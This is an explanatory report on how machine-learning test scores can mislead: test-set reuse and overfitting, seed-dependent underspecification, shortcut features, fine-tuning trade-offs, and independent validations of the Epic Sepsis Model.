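The size of the correction depends on the method. Reweighting the new images by the 40-worker frequencies reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard correction for the noise that remains even with 40 workers reduced it to 4.6. A fitted statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5, leaving about 30% of the original drop unexplained. Engstrom and colleagues could not separate the possible causes of this remainder, which include overfitting, other differences between the images, and further bias from workers who are stricter or more lenient than average.

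Their correction shrank the drop that overfitting might explain, but it also weakened one argument against overfitting. In their analysis, the slope for ImageNet fell from 1.13 to 1.01 (± 0.09), so it is no longer clearly above one. There is still no sign of diminishing returns, but a slope of 0.95 would also fit the data. The critique does not apply directly to CIFAR-10, where two researchers chose the images by hand without matching frequencies.

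### Over a hundred Kaggle competitions

Kaggle competitions avoid this difficulty because the company normally splits each test set at random into a public part, used for the leaderboard, and a private part. Both parts contain the same kind of items, so a difference in scores larger than sampling error is evidence of overfitting.

Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues used this design in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covers 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 that Kaggle scored by plain accuracy, and compared public with private scores in three ways:

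1. Across all submissions, the two scores lay close to equality in 33 of the 34 contests.
2. Among the top 10% by public score, where overfitting should be worst, some contests showed a gap, but in the four with the most submissions it was about 1 point at most.
3. Compared with a random division of each submission's mistakes, large gaps were more common than chance predicts, especially among the top submissions.

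The third comparison shows that some overfitting probably occurred. However, it can detect very small effects because some contests had around 200,000 test items. The calculation also treats submissions as independent, although many came from the same software libraries. One contest drew over 35,000 submissions and still showed no large gap.

Five accuracy contests had clearly higher public than private scores on average:

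- In a contest on detecting surfaces with a robot, the organisers confirmed that the division into public and private parts was not properly random.
- A contest on brain recordings had about 4,000 test items, but they came from only seven people.
- One contest had a public part of 90 items.
- Two had private parts of 209 and 100 items.

Roelofs and colleagues attribute these gaps to faults in the contests. They note that the gaps shrank among the best submissions, whereas overfitting should have widened them. They suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum, based on how the score gap varied with test-set size, but caution that a reliable recommendation would need broader study.

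Contestants also knew that the private part of the test data would decide the final ranking, so they had a reason not to optimise too heavily for the public score. A product team whose release depends on one internal score has less reason to avoid this.

Much of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers, so independent confirmation is valuable. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* cites a new test set that Yadav and Bottou built for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, on which they saw no overfitting. The Delft results from 2026 are consistent with this. However, some of Schneider and colleagues' searches ended in severe overtuning. The elastic net, a simple linear method, was the least prone to it, while neural networks and CatBoost, a tree-based method, were the most prone.

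### Why reuse did so little damage

Researchers have offered several explanations, and each has limits.

The models may be too similar for one to fit quirks of the test set that the others don't. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and measured how often both were right or both wrong on the same image. If two models with error rates μ₁ and μ₂ made mistakes independently, they would agree on a share μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂) of the images, which averages 0.62 for these models. The actual average was 0.85. Mania and colleagues calculate that, without taking this similarity into account, 50,000 images are enough to measure every one of about 257,000 models to within 1 percentage point, if all the models are fixed in advance. Taking the similarity into account raises the number of models fourfold.

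This gain is smaller than it sounds because the bound is logarithmic, so for a given number of models the guaranteed error falls by only about 4%. Mania and colleagues get a far larger number, 100 million, by assuming that models make errors independently on every image outside an easy group, which they admit is not quite true. They leave open whether models are as similar in tasks other than image classification.

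A large number of classes also makes overfitting harder. A randomly chosen label is right half the time when there are two classes, but only once in a thousand when there are 1,000. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that, in the worst case, the number of scores an attacker needs to inflate accuracy by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. Their best attack on ImageNet gained about 3 points after 5,000 queries. It started from a good existing model and chose only between that model's two most likely labels for each image, in effect reducing 1,000 classes to two. Schneider and colleagues describe a pattern in their tuning records that fits the theory. The number of classes cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the meta-analysis also found mostly small gaps in 40 contests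 scored by AUC, a measure used mainly for problems with two classes.

Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang proposed another explanation in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). They imagine an expert who fell asleep when the test set was created and ask how much someone would have to tell her before she could rebuild a given model. A model that needs only a short description cannot contain much information about the test items. If the description takes *b* bits, there are at most 2ᵇ such models, and the bound for a fixed list gives an error of at most

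√((*b* · ln 2 + ln 40) / (2*n*))

with 95% confidence. This holds even for models that researchers chose after seeing earlier scores, because the list covers everything they could have described in that length. Suppose a description takes 400 bits. With 50,000 test images the limit is 5.3 points, but with 2,000 it is 26.5. The estimate also depends on a judgement about what the expert already knew. It can therefore show that severe overfitting is impossible on a very large test set, but it says little about a small one.

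Recht and colleagues add that researchers mostly build on models that beat the previous record and ignore the rest, so they may behave as if a Ladder were in place. Recht and colleagues found little evidence for preferring one explanation over another. A developer who doesn't know which condition protected ImageNet cannot be sure that a different test set has the same protection.

### What carries over to a safety-related component

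Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, who co-wrote several of these studies, argues in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that model rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, ahead of evaluations of individual models. Likewise, a team with a large, randomly drawn test set can cite this evidence to justify reusing the set to rank similar candidates, but not to claim that the winning score predicts performance in use.

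Safety-related test sets often lack the features that helped the benchmarks resist overfitting. For example, a team might have 200 independent foggy frames for testing a stop-sign detector against a separate fog requirement. At an accuracy of 95%, the standard error is 1.5 points, compared with 0.2 points for a typical model on ImageNet's 50,000 images. The highest-scoring of 100 equally accurate detectors would, on average, score about 3.9 points above its true accuracy if the detectors' errors were independent, and 1.2 points above it if the errors had a correlation of 0.9. The task also has only two answers, sign or no sign, so it lacks the protection that many classes provide.

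The risk of overfitting is greater when there are few failures. At 95%, the detector fails on ten of the 200 frames, and an engineer can study all ten in an afternoon. If she adds similar images to the training data and the new detector gets five of the ten right, its score rises to 97.5%. Some of that gain may carry over to other foggy scenes, but it could also be specific to the street corners in those five frames. A typical model gets about 12,000 ImageNet images wrong, too many for anyone to fix by hand in this way.

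The five exceptional Kaggle contests are therefore more relevant to safety work than the typical ones. Thousands of brain recordings from seven people are like thousands of video frames from a few drives, or thousands of scans from a few hospitals. The suggested minimum of 10,000 items should be read as 10,000 independent items. Few teams will have that many for each condition in their operating domain.

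A team can copy Kaggle's design by withholding a random half of its internal test data and scoring past candidates on it once, at the end. With 2,000 images in total and 95% accuracy, a model's scores on the two halves must differ by about 1.9 points to exceed ordinary sampling error. Averaging over many candidates helps little because they are all scored on the same images. A small gap would therefore be weak evidence that no overfitting had occurred, and the team would still need verification data for the score it reports.

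If the score then falls on the verification data, the ImageNet replication suggests checking how people chose the images before attributing the fall to tuning. The same annotators can judge a mixture of internal test images and verification images without knowing which set each image came from. Their judgements need to be new, because reusing those that selected the images would hide the bias, as it did in the ImageNet replication.

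## Models with similar test scores that behave differently on changed inputs

An accurate test score can still be a poor predictor of performance on other kinds of input. Two detectors might both find 95% of stop signs in clear weather, while one finds 90% in fog and the other 70%. Researchers have found cases where performance on the original test and on changed inputs rise together, cases where they are almost unrelated, and cases where one rises as the other falls.

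### Copies that differ only in their random seed

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting values of its parameters. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and developers usually treat it as unimportant. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet with identical settings apart from the seed. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on a much bigger image collection, varying only the seed in its final training stage. They scored all the copies on ordinary ImageNet images, artificially degraded versions of those images, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

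| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

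If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of the 50 ResNet-50 copies would be about half a point apart on the ordinary images and 11 points apart on the pixelated ones. Sampling error cannot explain the 11-point gap, because the standard error on 50,000 images is only 0.2 points. The ordinary scores did not help predict which copies would score well on pixelated images. The spread was much smaller for brightness and ObjectNet, so the seed matters for some changes and hardly at all for others.

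D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform about equally well on familiar data. They illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate of transmission and D the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections *I* follows

d*I*/d*t* ≈ (β − 1/D) · *I*.

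We can therefore estimate β − 1/D from early case counts, but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but the epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once in the first and about 4.5% in the second. Collecting more early case counts would not distinguish them, but measuring how long patients stay infectious would.

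The same group found this problem in a system that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting values of the last training stage, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test set. The new camera's set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but after allowing for the smaller sample, the difference in spread was still 2.47 standard errors (one-sided *p* = 0.007).

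Two of the copies also gave probabilities that matched the true frequency of disease about equally well on the four familiar cameras, but differed markedly on the fifth. A clinic with that camera could therefore receive different risk estimates because of a choice that no one had thought about. Ten copies and one new camera are too few to show how common the problem is.

### Shortcut features

One common reason for such differences is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the development data but not in general. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Training favours any feature that reduces error, even one a doctor would consider irrelevant. If a shortcut and the intended feature work equally well on familiar data, how much the model relies on each may depend on the random seed.

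One example is a system that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Patients who need close monitoring often have blood tests at unusual hours, so the timing of a test helps predict the injury, but it also depends on how a particular hospital organises its work. Fifteen versions of the system scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on the standard test. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more between versions. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without any timestamps did just as well on the standard test.

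By contrast, the doctor who drew the ink marks may have known things about the patient that the photograph does not show. A classifier that ignores the marks could therefore lose accuracy on photographs from the same clinics, and removing the shortcut would then involve a trade-off.

*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports an experiment on buses and trucks that strengthened the link between a vehicle's colour and its type, raising the parameter that controls it from 0.75 to 0.9. Accuracy for trucks rose by 4.2%, but on a test set without the colour link, a standard measure of detection quality for trucks fell by 21%. Large pretrained models also rely on misleading associations. The best vision-language model tested on *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), a benchmark of such associations in images, scored only 37.9%.

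### When both scores rise together

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that a gain on a familiar test set usually comes with a gain on changed data, so the earlier results are not a reason to distrust every such gain. They trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and scored them on familiar and changed data. They plotted one score against the other on the scale used earlier for the ImageNet results, which applies the inverse of Φ to each accuracy. The points often lay very close to a straight line. In the following table, R² is the share of the variation in the changed-data scores that the line accounts for.

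| Change in the data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs chosen to resemble CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| Artificial fog on CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images from later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Rendered objects with new lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| Animal photographs from new cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| Animal photographs from new cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

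Changing a model's size, training time or number of training examples usually moved it along the line. On these tasks, a true improvement on familiar data normally brought an improvement on changed data.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical setting in which this happens. Two classes form clouds of points around opposite centres. The change in the data multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the width of the clouds by γ, and also displaces the centres in a random direction. When each point has many coordinates, a random direction is almost certainly close to perpendicular to the one the classifier uses, so the displacement has little effect. The accuracies then satisfy

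Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 84% accuracy on the old data has about 76% on the new data, and one with 97.7% has about 92%. The argument holds only if the direction of the change is unrelated to what the model has learned, which is not the case when the change breaks a shortcut the model relies on.

The line is also less useful for choosing between shortlisted models than an R² of 0.99 suggests, because R² depends on how widely the models' scores vary. If the changed-data scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the transformed scale, an R² of 0.99 leaves a scatter of 0.05 around the line, or about 0.9 percentage points for a model at 90%. Two models with the same score on the familiar data would then often differ by more than a point on the changed data. Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, while D'Amour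 and colleagues compared near-identical ones, so their results are compatible.

### Effective robustness

The line makes it possible to ask whether a model copes with change better than its ordinary score would predict. Its effective robustness is

ρ(*f*) = A_new(*f*) − L(A_old(*f*)),

where A_old and A_new are its accuracies on the familiar and changed data, and L is the prediction from a line fitted to models that learned only from the familiar kind of data. On the CIFAR-10 replication described earlier, the line predicts 84.5% on the new images for a model that scores 93% on the old ones. A model that scored 93% and 88% would have an effective robustness of 3.5 points.

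High effective robustness, like a small generalisation gap, does not make a model the best choice. A model that scored 80% on the original test and 70% on the changed inputs would have an effective robustness of 7.5 points, because the line predicts only 62.5%, but it would still be much worse than the other model.

Readers also need to check how a paper defines effective robustness. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines it as accuracy on changed data divided by accuracy on familiar data. Suppose one model scores 93% on familiar data and 84.5% on changed data, and another scores 97% and 91.2%. Both lie on the CIFAR-10 line, so neither has effective robustness in the original sense, but the second looks more robust by the ratio, at 0.94 compared with 0.91.

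Models pretrained on broad data and used without further training are notable exceptions. Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet models directly to CIFAR-10 and found that they followed a different line, with a smaller drop on the new images. Fine-tuning, which means further training on the task's own data, raised these models' scores on the original test but returned them to the ordinary line, removing their extra robustness.

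### Exceptions to the line

Sometimes accuracy on new data has no linear relationship to accuracy on familiar data. In tests on breast-tissue images, Miller and colleagues found that models with about 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to 95% at a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, but strong data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, reduced it.

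A small change in the type of disturbance can matter too. R² was only 0.44 when independent random noise was added to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 photographs, but 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs. A developer who has found a linear relationship for fog therefore cannot assume that there is one for sensor noise.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, report several real datasets on which models that did better on changed data did worse on familiar data. They argue that common practice hides such cases. For example, if a team trains 100 models and selects only the ten that score highest on familiar data for testing on changed data, it can miss a model that scores two points lower on familiar data but much higher on changed data.

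Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify one possible cause: incorrect labels combined with nuisance features, which are inputs unrelated to the correct answer. The intended features cannot explain a wrong label, so a model that fits it must use others, and nuisance features allow it to memorise the example. This may do little harm while the nuisance features behave as they did in training, but if they change, the model's weights on them can cause many errors. The paper proves a lower bound on the resulting error for a linear classifier, and reports that accuracy on familiar data can become negatively correlated with accuracy on changed data. Checking the labels may therefore be worthwhile even if the ordinary test score is good.

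### When a test of changed inputs is misleading

A test set of changed inputs can also be misleading, for instance when most of its items leave a shortcut intact. Suppose colour still identifies the vehicle in 90% of the images. A model that relies on shape gets 90% right whether or not the colour is typical. A model that relies on colour gets 95% right when the colour is typical, but only 60% when it is not. The colour-based model has the higher average, 91.5%, although it is much worse on the images the test was meant to probe. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) addresses this problem by examining whether a benchmark's overall score represents performance across its subdomains.

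Developers can also misjudge how different their held-out data is from their training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examined classifiers that detect malicious instructions to language models. Ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the source datasets before dividing them, gave an AUC of 0.996. Holding out one whole dataset at a time gave 0.912, which means that the share of pairs of one malicious and one harmless input ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. A team working on stop-sign recognition could run the same comparison by holding out all the images from one city or camera at a time.

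A low score on changed inputs may also mean that those inputs are difficult for any model. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how road users will move, therefore compares each model with a counterpart whose training data was not deliberately made to differ from the test data. If a detector finds 80% of signs in fog and a counterpart trained on many foggy examples finds 82%, most of the first detector's errors come from the difficulty of fog. If the counterpart finds 93%, the first detector's training data is the more likely cause.

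### A real trade-off in fine-tuning

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared retraining all of a pretrained network with retraining only its last layer, a choice many developers face when they adapt one. The network's feature extractor turns an image into a list of numbers, and the last layer turns those numbers into an answer.

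The researchers compared these methods on six familiar datasets and ten changed test sets. They chose each model's settings using only familiar validation data. They also tried a two-stage method, which trains the last layer first and then the whole network. Each entry below gives accuracy on the familiar data, then on the changed data.

| Test | Full fine-tuning | Last layer only | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
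| Average | 85.1% / 59.3% | 82.9% / 66.2% | 85.7% / 68.9% |
| Animals, then different species of the same animals | 97.1% / 77.8% | 96.5% / 82.2% | 97.8% / 82.6% |
| CIFAR-10, then STL-10, a set from another source | 97.3% / 82.4% | 91.8% / 85.1% | 97.5% / 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10, then its close replication | 97.3% / 92.3% | 91.8% / 82.7% | 97.5% / 93.5% |
| Satellite images of North America, then of Africa and Europe | 56.5% / 32.0% | 49.1% / 36.6% | 51.8% / 36.8% |
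| Sketches, then photographs, paintings and clip art | 84.5% / 55.5% | 89.4% / 79.7% | 91.6% / 80.7% |

On average, full fine-tuning scored 2.2 points higher than training only the last layer on familiar data and 6.9 points lower on changed data, but the results varied widely across the ten changed test sets. Full fine-tuning scored about 18 to 24 points lower on three of them and 2.5 to 6 points lower on five. It scored higher on the other two, both of which closely replicate the familiar data. For the sketches, there was no trade-off because full fine-tuning did worse on both familiar and changed data.

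### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar and colleagues explain the loss by analysing a simple linear network. To illustrate their argument, suppose each input has two measurements, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the correct output is 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂. Pretraining has produced an ideal feature, *x*₁ + *x*₂, so the last layer only needs to multiply it by 2. In the familiar data, *x*₂ is always zero.

1. If the developer trains only the last layer, it learns the multiplier 2. The model computes 2(*x*₁ + *x*₂), which is correct for every input.
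2. In full fine-tuning, the multiplier starts at a poor value, here zero, and changes at the same time as the feature. Training can alter the weight on *x*₁ but not the weight on *x*₂, because *x*₂ is always zero and never affects the error.
3. Training ends when the multiplier times the weight on *x*₁ equals 2. With very small training steps, the multiplier reaches about 1.25 and the weight about 1.60.
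4. The model now computes 2*x*₁ + 1.25*x*₂. It is correct on all the familiar data, but for an input with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1 it returns 1.25 instead of 2.

The familiar and unfamiliar parts of the feature no longer fit together, which Kumar and colleagues call feature distortion. Stopping training earlier would not help in this example, because the multiplier never exceeds 1.25. Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for linear networks in general, if the pretrained features are good and the changed data differs enough from the familiar data. In their experiments, even choosing the stopping point and learning rate by performance on the changed data raised full fine-tuning to only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training only the last layer.

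They also measured how far the features moved in a real network during fine-tuning. On the animal images, the average distance was 0.0188 for familiar examples and 0.0167 for changed ones. The difference is in the predicted direction but fairly small. In the linear theory, features in directions absent from the training data do not move at all, so the theory is at best an approximation of what happens in a deep network.

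Full fine-tuning has an advantage when the pretrained features lack something the task needs, because it can repair them. With a weaker pretrained network, it scored 96% on the familiar animal images and 71% on the changed ones, while last-layer training scored 92% and 66%. The trade-off therefore depends on the quality of the pretrained features and the size of the change.

### Two ways to reduce the conflict

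The two-stage method works by giving the last layer a good starting value. In the numerical example, the first stage finds the multiplier 2, which leaves no error for the second stage to correct, so the feature stays intact. In the real network, features of the familiar animal images moved about 17 times less than in ordinary fine-tuning. Two-stage training had the best average on both kinds of data and used about the same amount of computing.

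It did not remove every conflict. On the satellite images, it scored 4.7 points lower than full fine-tuning on North America and 4.8 points higher on Africa and Europe. The second difference is uncertain because the 90% interval for full fine-tuning was ±3.5 points. A developer whose product will process only images of North America would have good reason to prefer full fine-tuning.

Weight averaging is another remedy. Kumar and colleagues note that Wortsman and colleagues (2021) reduced the same trade-off with a method now known as WiSE-FT, which combines the parameters of a pretrained model before and after fine-tuning:

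θ = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after.

θ stands for the full list of parameters. The result is the original model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1. The developer aims to find a value in between that keeps most of the gain on familiar data and much of the original robustness, and can score eleven values of α, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, without retraining.

### How to tell which pattern applies

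A developer can find out how familiar and changed performance are related for her own component by testing more than the current favourite.

1. Train several copies of the leading design with different seeds, and score each one separately in every important condition.
2. Plot the familiar score against the score in each condition for all the candidates in the model development log, including those the team abandoned.
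3. Add candidates trained in other ways, such as last-layer-only training, because adjusting a single design may only move it along one line.
4. Change one suspected shortcut at a time in otherwise identical images, for example by fading the red of a stop sign, and count how often the answer changes.

| Pattern in the plot | Likely meaning | Consequence for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores rise along a narrow line | Improvements carry over to this condition | Prefer the higher familiar score, but check the finalists separately |
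| Equal familiar scores, widely different scores in the condition | The procedure is underspecified | Choose by the condition, which need not cost familiar accuracy |
| One score rises as the other falls | There may be a real trade-off | Try other training methods, then decide by the operating domain |

The number of copies matters because a lucky seed can make a design look better than it is. With the standard deviation of 2.4 points that D'Amour and colleagues found for pixelated images, two designs with one copy each would have to differ by about 6.7 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. With five copies each, about 3 points would be enough. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) reports simulations in which variation between seeds raises the evidence needed to claim that one medical imaging model beats another. Averages across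 copies help the team choose a design, but the team will release one particular copy, which needs its own tests.

The team should also decide in advance how it will select the final model. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared methods designed to cope with new kinds of data across seven collections of datasets, and found that carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best of these methods. They also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for selecting the final model. For the stop-sign detector, the rule might be to consider only candidates that score at least 95% in clear weather, and choose the one that scores highest in the worst weather condition.

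Developers who repeatedly use scores on changed data to choose between models can overfit to that data, as they can to any other. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that validation scores substantially overestimated the performance of models corrected for shortcuts, and sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings. On most of its datasets, the smallest groups had only two validation examples. A model that is right half the time on such a group has a one in four chance of getting both examples right, so a search over 30 settings will almost certainly find one that does. The developer therefore needs enough independent examples of each condition in both the validation and verification data.

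Collecting labelled examples can be slow, so several methods estimate accuracy from unlabelled ones. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses the rate at which pairs of models give the same answer. This rate often follows a line like the one for accuracy. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), an agreement-based method ranked models well on two kinds of changed images, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98. Estimating the accuracy itself is harder. *ALSA* (2025) compared seven estimators on a newer version of CIFAR-10 and found average errors from 0.6 to 8.7 points. The estimator that was most accurate on that dataset was off by 7.3 points on corrupted images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Such estimates can help a team decide which conditions to label first, but they are too unreliable to show that a detector meets a 95% requirement.

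## A sepsis prediction model outside its development hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model performed much worse in independent tests than its developer had reported, for reasons that are still only partly clear. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. It accounts for a third of hospital deaths in the United States, according to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the model in 2018 to warn hospital staff before sepsis set in, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

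### How Epic built and tested the model

The first version is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each item of data from the patient's record by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that antibiotics are among the inputs. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital, chose 6.

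Epic developed the model on over 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015 at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Michigan Medicine was not one of the three systems.

AUC is again the usual measure of such a model. Here it is the chance that the model gives a hospital stay with sepsis a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic's fact sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) noted in *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* that Epic had not published a validation study.

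### The 2021 validation at Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as involving sepsis if it met the surveillance definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if the patient had a diagnostic code, two signs of body-wide inflammation and one sign of organ dysfunction, with the signs occurring within six hours of one another. By this standard, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis.

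The AUC was 0.63, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.64, so sampling error cannot explain the shortfall from 0.76. At Michigan's threshold, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%), although it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). These figures imply about seven false alarms for every correct one. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the stays that the model correctly flagged, so staff would have had to respond to alerts on about 38 patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have improved.

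### Scores before treatment began

A validation like this one counts any high score before the patient meets the definition of sepsis as a success, even if a doctor has already begun treatment. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. The order becomes an input to the model, the score passes the threshold at 10:15, and the patient meets the definition at 10:55. The validation records a warning 40 minutes ahead, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis before the alert.

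Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. They studied 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and looked for the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to assess suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition. The researchers then recalculated the model's performance with three cut-off times.

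| Scores counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until then or the first relevant order, whichever came first | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from after sepsis had set in, so it cannot measure early warning. The fall between the second and third rows is consistent with leakage, but the records also held less information earlier in the stay. When the first order came, sepsis patients' records contained a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 79 when the patients met the definition of sepsis.

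Kamran and colleagues built a simple model to separate the two effects. It used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a loss of 0.09, while Epic's model lost 0.15. The 0.06 difference roughly indicates how much Epic's model depended on doctors' actions, though the models also differed in other ways.

The researchers represented each stay by its highest score, which probably lowered the AUC of both models. Half of the sepsis patients met the definition within five hours, whereas stays without sepsis lasted a median of 86 hours and often had more chances to produce a high score. An AUC of 0.47 therefore does not necessarily mean that the model ranked patients backwards.

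Other evidence on the first version is mixed. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that it detected 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes. However, MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, reports that emergency patients flagged by an Epic algorithm received antibiotics sooner, and spent more days alive and out of hospital, when staff could see the warnings. An alert might speed up treatment even if a doctor already suspects sepsis. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

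### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic disputed the 2021 findings, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company also said that customers had access to information about the model's accuracy and training, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which combines many small decision trees. Each hospital can retrain it on its own records. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis that requires worsening organ function around the time of a suspected infection. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic said that Sepsis-3 "didn't exist when we developed our first sepsis model".

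In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version at four health systems, all of which had retrained it locally.

| Health system | Encounters | AUC before sepsis onset | AUC before doctors acted | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
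| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 54,420 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

Epic's own figures for this version, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the independent results. The first version had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites, and the second did better at every one. The comparison used the Sepsis-3 definition, which favoured the second version because Epic had trained it to predict sepsis defined that way. Still, its AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first relevant order, which suggests that it depends much less than the first version on doctors already suspecting sepsis.

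It is harder to establish whether the model finds patients whom doctors would have missed. The study used orders for cultures and antibiotics to infer a suspected infection, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised would not count as a case. Staff also saw the alerts during the study, which may have prompted some of the orders. Even a warning before Sepsis-3 onset can come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. They recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before onset under the Sepsis-3 definition.

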